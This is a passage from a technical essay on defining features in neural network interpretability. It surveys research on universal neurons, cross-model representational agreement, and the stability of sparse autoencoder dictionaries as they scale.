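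Gurnee and colleagues suggest that GPT2-small may have a higher share of universal neurons because such neurons become less common as models grow. They cite Bills and colleagues' finding that neurons in larger models are harder to explain, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole reason, because Pythia-160M has as many MLP neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, so redundancy may contribute. Dravid and colleagues found a falling share of matched neurons, which fits the suggestion about model size, but they required no minimum correlation, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

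The universal neurons had unusually large weights and unusually negative biases. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons probably reduced the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. The negative biases kept them inactive most of the time, but they occasionally became very active, as a neuron dedicated to a sparse feature should. The inputs to other neurons' activation functions roughly followed a bell curve, as one would expect of a sum of many small, unrelated contributions.

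Most universal neurons fell into a few families. The most common type, found mainly in the first two layers, responds to one particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to subjects such as medicine or places in Canada. In later layers, most universal neurons are easier to describe by their effects than by what they respond to. For instance, one lowers the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050. Such neurons support Wattenberg and Viégas's doubts about the phrase "properties of the input".

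A universal neuron may respond to more than one feature. If a shared property accounts for a fraction v of the variance in each of two neurons, and properties that only one of them responds to account for the rest, their correlation is v. At a correlation of 0.8, a fifth of each neuron's variance could therefore come from properties that don't affect the other. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same network, including 105 that respond to the marker that opens a text. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the duplicates respond to a common feature but each also responds to different rare ones. In support of this, they found that very few of the duplicates had the same weights. The duplicates also mean that the 1,253 universal neurons represent considerably fewer than 1,253 features.

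On average, a universal neuron's best match in the most similar network was only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one network usually had one in all four. This suggests that these neurons form reliably, but four comparisons are too few to establish that. Requiring a high average across the four networks also tends to exclude neurons that match closely in only some of them, which makes the gap look smaller.

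### Matching units in vision models

Networks that differ only in their random seed are a weak test of universality. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper also led by Dravid, compares networks trained for different tasks: a generative adversarial network, which produces images, and several networks that analyse images. The researchers ran 1,600 generated images through all of them and compared where in each image every unit was active. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most similar units. A unit in the generator counted as a Rosetta neuron only if it had a match in every other network.

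They found such units for visual concepts ranging from edges to faces, and often found several for the same concept, which they grouped together. A network that generates faces and one that recognises them are unlikely to share units unless those units are useful for describing faces in general. However, the test images came from the generator, so the method couldn't find a shared unit for anything the generator never produces.

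Dravid and colleagues extended the method to larger vision models trained with several different objectives, matching each with an image generator. For several hundred units, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated the unit most strongly and asked whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched units and less often for unmatched ones. This is expected if matched units increasingly represent individual features, although a unit whose strongest activations share one feature may still respond more weakly to others.

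### Agreement between whole representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known universality claim of recent years, that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper compares representations rather than individual neurons. It describes each representation by its *kernel*, a table of how similar the network's activation vectors are for each pair of inputs. Two networks agree if they treat the same pairs as similar.

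Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average fraction of picture-caption pairs that the two lists share. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

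Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other. The researchers give three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. Their argument about larger networks resembles the limit definition, since both imply that differences between networks come partly from a lack of capacity. However, the highest agreement between language and vision models was 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two in ten neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong or weak.

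Part of the apparent trend came from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a layer's width even when the two representations are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair's score, which can be higher just by chance when there are more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and measured how high the scores went by chance. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a widely used measure that compares whole kernels, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the overall geometry.

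Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the nearest-neighbour result. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which may include pictures that share only a broad category. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when they always compared the nearest 1%. The two models therefore agree on broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues would expect from overlapping internet data, but not on finer distinctions. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models also no longer followed the trend towards greater agreement with vision.

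Most of this criticism does not rule out the limit definition. A feature is relative to a distribution of data, so networks trained on text and on pictures need not have the same features. Two networks of the same kind still agreed much more closely in the enlarged collections, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. But even perfect agreement of this sort would give no information about neurons, which is a problem for the definition.

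### Why similar geometry does not give matching neurons

The table below shows the cat and car networks again. Network A's neurons stand for cat and car, and network B's stand for their sum and difference, rescaled and shifted so that no activation is negative.

| Picture | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
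| car | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

In both networks, the cat picture is about 1.4 away from the car picture and 1 away from the picture with both. All the other distances also match, because B is A after a rotation and a shift. A measure based on distances would show perfect agreement, although network B has no neuron for cats or for cars.

The example also shows why the rotated baseline matters. If the four pictures are equally common, each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 (ignoring the sign) with each neuron in B, well above the cut-off of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used without such a baseline. The correlation comes from the shared geometry, and a random rotation would often produce one about as high.

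*Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls two networks *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's activations into the other's, and *strongly aligned* if individual neurons match apart from rescaling. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that only the geometry converges, with the "convergent basis hypothesis", that the axes do too. It compares trained vision networks before and after rotation and finds that the original axes match better than chance.

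De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran this test on 12 language models. They compared the residual streams, whose architecture gives little reason to expect the axes to match. They paired each axis in one model with its best match in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in every comparison. More than nine-tenths of the apparent match between axes therefore came from shared geometry. The best rotation they found matched far better than the original axes.

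MLP layers have a privileged basis, so there is more reason to expect their neurons to match across networks. De Varda and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Yamins and Nayebi (2026) that networks trained on the same hard task can converge neuron by neuron in such layers. The universal neurons in GPT-2 are consistent with this result, but just over 1% of neurons in GPT2-medium passed the test for universality, so real language models are still far from strong alignment.

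### From agreement to features

Even closely matched neurons may not represent the same property. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be highly correlated in ordinary photographs. Pictures of fur coats and shaved dogs would distinguish them, but such pictures are rare in the usual test sets. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structures don't establish what those structures represent. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing matched neurons on unusual inputs and checking whether changing their activations has the same effect in both networks.

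Agreement can also have causes other than the one the limit definition assumes. Architecture is one possible cause, though it can't produce much agreement without training. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks, and in de Varda and colleagues' study the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training. But architecture could still influence what networks learn. The GPT-2 neurons that respond to a token's position, or to the marker that opens a text, may depend on how these models process text. A large network that encoded position differently might not need them. The four networks in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors were all convolutional, which means they apply the same small detectors across the whole image. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to choose similar designs, partly because those designs suit the available hardware.

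Shared training data is less of a problem because the definition already ties features to a distribution, but it limits how far a result extends. Neurons that recur in five copies of GPT-2 may reflect peculiarities of one collection of web pages. The data used for testing matters too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation combines a trained model with the inputs it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. Curve detectors have better support than most candidate features because they recur when either the architecture or the training data changes.

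A property can still be a feature even if two networks lack matching neurons for it, because both networks may be below its size threshold. The choice of unit also matters. Ognev and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that separately trained sparse autoencoders disagree on most of their entries even when only the seed differs.

A property that only one network represents can also affect what that network does. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which toy networks learned different algorithms for the same task, so the steps that produce the answer in one network may be absent from another. Dravid and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons that language models share. This shows that the shared neurons matter, but it doesn't rule out that the others matter too. In GPT2-medium, almost 99% of the neurons fail the test for universality, and together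 they may account for much of the network's computation.

This is a serious gap for safety. Suppose a company's model has a neuron that makes it give false answers about one subject, and four retrained copies have no such neuron. If larger networks don't reliably develop one either, the property the neuron represents is not a feature under the limit definition. An auditor who listed only features would leave it out, even though switching off the neuron would change the model's answers.

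## Replacing neurons with ever larger dictionaries

Most neurons in language models don't stand for a single feature, so researchers often look for dedicated units in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder instead. A second limit definition, with the same form as the first, therefore defines a feature of a layer as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large dictionary trained on that layer will reliably dedicate an entry. Bricken and colleagues proposed a similar idea when they conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. Smaller dictionaries would cover roughly the same range of properties with less specific entries.

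In this version the network stays fixed and only the dictionary grows. This suits an auditor, who needs to know what one trained model contains, not what a larger model would contain. The definition also applies to the residual stream, which has no neurons, and can include features that the network holds in superposition. Dictionaries also take far less compute to train than language models, so researchers can repeat the training often enough to measure how reliably an entry forms.

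The drawback is that the dictionary and the network have different training objectives. A network gains a dedicated neuron if this improves its predictions, while a dictionary gains an entry if this helps to express the layer's activations as a sum of only a few entries. The sparsity penalty therefore affects which units are found, and a dictionary may contain an entry for something that plays no separate role in the network.

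### Feature splitting

In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 entries, one entry was specific to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three such entries, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Together, the three entries covered what the single one had. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into the same token, so one digit token never follows another. The third entry puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a feature they had not thought to look for in a single-layer model.

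The larger dictionary was more informative here, but splitting is awkward for the definition. Base64 had its own entry at 512 but not at 4,096, so it is in the same position as dog in the invented table unless the entry reappears in a larger dictionary. One of the largest dictionaries had more than a hundred entries for the word "the", each for a different kind of context.

Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped, because the dictionary would then contain the final entries. Bricken and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew, some entries split while others merged with their neighbours to form new ones, so the history of the entries did not form a tree. A final set might still exist, but a small dictionary would not simply be a coarser version of it.

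### New entries and compound entries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a *canonical* set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

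To compare two sizes, they copied an entry from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the layer's activations. If the error fell, the entry carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was adding it twice. Such an entry is a refinement and has to replace one or more of the old entries. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they split the entries into two groups by whether the cosine between each one's direction and the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary was above or below 0.7.

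Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Both dictionaries had higher error than usual on text that activated this entry, but the smaller one's error rose twice as much. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as expected under the limit definition if different features have different size thresholds.

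The refinements are a more serious problem, because some of them resembled several old entries. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each as its own direction. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two entries. A dictionary with nine entries can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

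The usual sparsity penalty adds up the activations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a blue square with two separate entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry for "blue square" gives √2, or about 1.4. The larger dictionary lowers the penalty by using compounds, although they contain no new information. These are mixtures like those in the cat+car problem, except that here extra room produces them instead of removing them.

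The penalty doesn't limit this to pairs. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation vector in its training data, each with a threshold so high that no other vector activates it. This works if, for example, all the vectors have the same length. The dictionary would reconstruct the data perfectly with one active entry at a time, and each entry would stand for one token in one document. Real dictionaries are much smaller, but the example shows that the limit can't just mean adding entries while the data and the penalty stay the same.

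To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries. An average of four entries were enough to approximate each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

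However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Einstein's direction may be the sum of "scientist", "famous", "German" and something specific to Einstein, which would justify a separate entry. The experiment shows only that many entries are at least partly compound. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

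### Tiling a continuous feature

Some properties, such as temperature or a person's age, vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for several such properties and found that they lay along smooth curves, or *manifolds*. A dictionary can represent a curve by *tiling* it with many entries that each cover a short stretch. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that this might be why splitting continued.

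Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out the effect of tiling as a dictionary grows. They first trained dictionaries on points around a circle. As they added entries, each entry covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, leveling off only after dozens of entries.

Every entry that tiles the circle is unavailable for other features. To see how training would divide the entries, suppose that feature i is present with probability pᵢ, that it receives nᵢ of the dictionary's N entries, and that its loss when present is Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training then minimises

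Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N.

If every feature is either on or off, a single dictionary entry for a feature captures the whole benefit, and a second adds nothing. The N most frequent features therefore get one entry each, as the limit definition requires.

For a continuous feature, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as n^−β. They also assume that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α). At the best allocation, one more entry must help every feature equally. This makes pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) the same for all features, so nᵢ is proportional to

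i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If β is smaller than α, this falls so steeply that the most common features take up a fixed share of the entries, however large the dictionary. The number of features with at least one entry then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many entries would cover only about 5.4 times as many features.

A single continuous feature can have this effect. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary with 100 million entries in which only the most common feature was continuous and the rest were on or off. The dictionary covered just 3 million features because nearly all the other entries tiled the continuous one.

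A large enough dictionary would have an entry for every on-or-off feature, so the limit still works as a definition for those. But when entries tile a circle, doubling their number halves the length of the arc each one covers, so no particular arc keeps its entry as the dictionary grows. Under the "usually" reading, neither the circle nor any arc of it would count as a feature.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows the values of α and β for a language model. They also found a reason for optimism, because when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the dictionaries did not tile and the loss levelled off early.

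### Training the same dictionary twice

An entry could also fail the definition because it forms in only some training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

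Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines which activations turn it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They called an entry shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, a value that random directions in a layer of this size would almost never reach.

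The dictionaries shared only 42% of their entries. For dictionaries with 131,072 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries appeared in just one. Some of those entries looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the entry paired with it in another dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

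The shared fraction fell as the dictionaries grew, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that dictionaries "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". This is evidence against whole dictionaries converging, but it doesn't refute the limit definition, which applies to one feature at a time. The number of shared entries can rise while the shared fraction falls, as happened with the neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched.

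Testing the definition requires a probability for each entry. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated these probabilities in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For every entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original entry's. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder directions.

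On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few entries were close to that average. About 52% were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. So roughly 8,500 entries satisfy the "usually" reading at this dictionary size, allowing a failure rate of 5%. The studies of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia compared too few networks for such an estimate.

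The proportions depended on how the dictionary enforced sparsity. TopK and JumpReLU are two alternatives to the standard penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. "Explained variance" is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the dictionary reproduces.

| Method | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
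|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

The standard penalty gave by far the most reliable entries but the least accurate reconstruction. The meaning of "reliably" therefore depends on the type of autoencoder and the number of active entries, neither of which is a property of the network under study. With more training, the unstable share in the main setting fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

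An entry that keeps reappearing is still better evidence that the network learned something than an entry that people can describe, which may reflect only the text that went into the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the entries could still score well. Bricken and colleagues had already found recognisable entries for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", after shuffling their model's weights.

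All these runs used the same data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of entries in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that met Paulo and Belrose's test. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active entries per token instead of the number for each token.

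| Tokens | Standard penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the same entries. These percentages may also overstate the agreement, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching entries have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights, which would make agreement easier.

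Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same entries as one trained on all of it. Two of the conditions are that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one best dictionary exists, apart from the order of its entries. The second condition is close to assuming that the limit exists, so the theorem can't be used to show that it does.

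### Dictionaries for different models

Strictly, the dictionary definition doesn't involve other networks, so a feature could be real in one model and absent from another. But if dictionaries recover something that networks learn from their data, similar networks should produce similar entries.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their one-layer model from a different random seed and gave it its own dictionary. They matched each entry in the first dictionary to the entry in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons. Entries with similar activations did not always have similar effects, at least by a simple measure. The activations of two entries that fired on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* had a correlation of 0.98, but the entries' effects on the scores of all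 possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Only the full stop that follows the abbreviation received a high score from both. The rest of the scores seemed to be interference that made little difference to the models' predictions.

Agreement is weaker between models that differ in more than their seed. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Michael Lan and others, 2024) found, according to Ghosh and colleagues, that the spaces spanned by the entries remain similar across language models. Ognev and colleagues add that matching entries after training, as that paper does, pairs only a minority of them. Both findings can be true for the same reason that networks can agree in geometry without having matching neurons.

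In *SharedSAE*, Ognev and colleagues avoided matching by training one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same entries. During training, the models mostly had to use the same entries for the same piece of text, and each model's entries had to reconstruct the other models' activations.

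The shared dictionary achieved 96.6% of the explained variance of four separate ones. Even when entries were selected separately for each model, an entry's activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of entries trained separately and matched afterwards. So models can share a list of entries with little loss of explained variance. But the training rewarded sharing, and several different shared lists might have worked equally well. The limit definition depends on whether separate dictionaries would arrive at the same list without that reward, and so far they mostly don't.

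### The case for a limit

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest argument that the limit exists. They assume that a layer's activations are sums of "atoms", with at most K active at a time, and ask what dictionaries should then contain.

Their first theorem addresses uniqueness. It assumes that the atoms occur in every combination of K, that their strengths vary freely, and that no small group of entries is close to redundant. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly needs at least K active entries, however large it is. If it has fewer entries than there are atoms, it needs at least 2K active entries for some activations.

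The condition about strengths rules out compounds. If an input is strongly blue but only slightly square, an entry for "blue square" with fixed proportions can't reproduce it. In Leask and colleagues' example, colours and shapes are either present or absent, so the theorem doesn't apply. It applies to real networks only if their features vary in strength independently of one another.

The second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be how often atom i is active, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m entries whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i whenever

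pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks towards zero while pᵢ stays the same. Every atom therefore has a size threshold, and more common atoms have lower ones. This is the same kind of limit that Elhage and colleagues described for neurons, but here it follows from stated assumptions.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of atoms falls as 1/rank², the guarantee covers only about √m of them, or roughly 360 for a dictionary with 131,072 entries, even ignoring the constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary allows exactly K active entries, and nobody knows K for a real network.

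Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a counterpart at all five larger sizes, and common entries were more likely to persist than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

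They also found that an entry lost through splitting can return. The table shows what share of the words starting with "a" the broadest entry for that initial letter covered in one model, broken down by the first two letters.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the entry for "a", and each included some of the direction for "a". The largest dictionary had an entry for "a" as well as one for each pair of letters. A researcher who stopped at 2,048 would have concluded that "a" was not a feature. The same could be true of base64, so it is risky to reject a feature because its entry has split.

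The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries have as many active entries as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active entries. This could also explain the Einstein example. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active entries stayed between 35 and 44. If the layer combines more features than that at a time, the larger dictionaries had to use compounds.

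However, Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that allowing more active entries made separate training runs agree less. In Peng and colleagues' theory, there is a right number of active entries, but the theory gives no way to find it. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and they name the residual stream as a natural next step. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose measured for Llama 3 8B is a reason to doubt that the result will carry over unchanged.

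### Stable subspaces and rare entries

A network can have stable structure even when its dictionary entries are unstable. Bhalla and colleagues point out that there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve. One run might place its entries at 0, 10 and 20 degrees of temperature and another at 5, 15 and 25, but both dictionaries would describe the same curve.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this idea. The unstable entries in each run occupied a smaller part of the layer's space than the stable ones, and that part was much the same in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data that contained 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The first 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

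In GPT-2, though, the shared part was large. By their measure, the unstable entries spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two sets of directions that each span more than half of a space will overlap considerably anyway, so this is much weaker evidence than two runs finding the same plane. A subspace also has no preferred axes, so knowing that a property lies somewhere in several hundred dimensions isn't enough to determine which entry represents it, or whether any does.

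The other defence is that the unstable entries matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Removing the stable entries still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

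This is reassuring for anyone who wants to describe what a model usually does, but less so for an auditor, because a dangerous property could be very rare in ordinary text and have almost no effect on average loss. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reliable ones. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal dictionary. An auditor would do better to search the combined pool before discarding anything, since the entry for the dangerous property might have formed in only one run.

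## The objection that the definition is circular

Elhage and colleagues admit that their definition is "slightly circular" but don't explain what makes it circular. A question on the forum LessWrong, *in the context of ai interp what is a feature exactly*, complains that the definition "just begs the question" of what a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This could mean that nobody can tell whether a neuron is dedicated to one feature without already knowing how to count features, that any failure can be blamed on the network not being "sufficiently large", or that the toy models assume the features they seem to explain.

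### Counting features

The worry about counting runs as follows.

1. A property is a feature if sufficiently large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to it.
2. A neuron is dedicated if it represents one feature and no other.
3. Nobody can tell whether a neuron represents one feature or two without already knowing what counts as one.
4. So nobody can use the definition to find out what the features are.

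Unless we already know which properties count as single features, we can describe every neuron as dedicated to something, even if only to "cat face or car front". Definitions of mixed neurons have the same problem. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to many *unrelated* features, from "multifaceted" ones, which respond to many types of feature. If a neuron fires for both shop fronts and shelves of groceries, somebody has to judge whether those are related. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues more generally that the limit definition only makes sense to someone who already accepts that "properties of the input" are real.

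Even complete knowledge of a network may not settle how many features it has. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical network that sorts objects into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next uses them to choose the answer. The first of these layers seems to have two features, but one could also count four, one for each kind of object, or twenty, one for each picture in a test set of twenty. The author thinks each count can be useful for some purpose.

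The best reply removes the words "dedicated" and "one feature" from the definition. A neuron's *activation profile* is the list of its activations on a large, fixed set of inputs. A profile recurs at a given network size if, in nearly all training runs at that size, some neuron's profile correlates with it above a chosen cut-off. A feature is a profile that recurs at every size above some threshold. Gurnee and colleagues measured this kind of recurrence in five copies of GPT-2 without naming any concept. They hoped the number of recurring neurons would approximate the number of independently meaningful ones, which would amount to counting features by recurrence.

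Arbitrary mixtures should fail this test. Suppose 1,000 features share 500 neurons in pairs, and each training run pairs them at random. A given pair then has a 1 in 999 chance of appearing in a second network, so two networks would have an average of 0.5 pairs in common. The closest match to a cat-and-car neuron would usually be something like a cat-and-shoe neuron. If the features are independent and vary equally, those two neurons have a correlation of 0.5. The cut-off has to be above 0.5 to reject that match, and above 0.71 to reject a match between a cat-and-car neuron and a neuron for cats alone.

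A distinction from philosophy helps explain a limitation of this reply. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a *vehicle*, the part of the network that carries information, and for its *content*, what the information is about. The limit definition involves both, because the neuron is a vehicle and the property of the input is its content. Recurrence lets researchers count vehicles without first counting contents, but it doesn't determine whether a recurring neuron stands for cats or for cat-shaped things.

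The choice of inputs matters here. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Likewise, if every cat-shaped thing in the test set is a cat, the two possible contents give the same profile.

### Mixtures that recur

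The reply would fail if mixed neurons recurred too. This is hard to test, because under the restated definition a cat-and-car profile that recurred in every large network would be a feature. To call it a counterexample, we need an independent idea of a mixture. Scherlis and colleagues provide one. They argue that we can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines several properties that vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data. Their criterion depends on the data, not the network, so it isn't circular. But it applies only when we know how the data arise, which is rarely true outside toy experiments.

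Some mixtures probably recur, since the toy models tended to use the same dimension for features that never occurred together. For sparse autoencoders, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) instead predicts that entries will mix features that often occur together. In that theory, mixing depends on how often two features coincide, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs have zero correlation but coincide in a quarter of the inputs. Either account gives a reason to expect that two networks or dictionaries trained on the same data will form the same mixtures.

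Peng and colleagues found a mixture that does not look arbitrary. In one of their dictionaries with 4,096 entries, a single entry responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Their dictionary with 131,072 entries had separate entries for these. They call the mixed entries "molecules" and attribute them to correlations between features in the training data. A second small dictionary trained on the same text might well form the same molecule.

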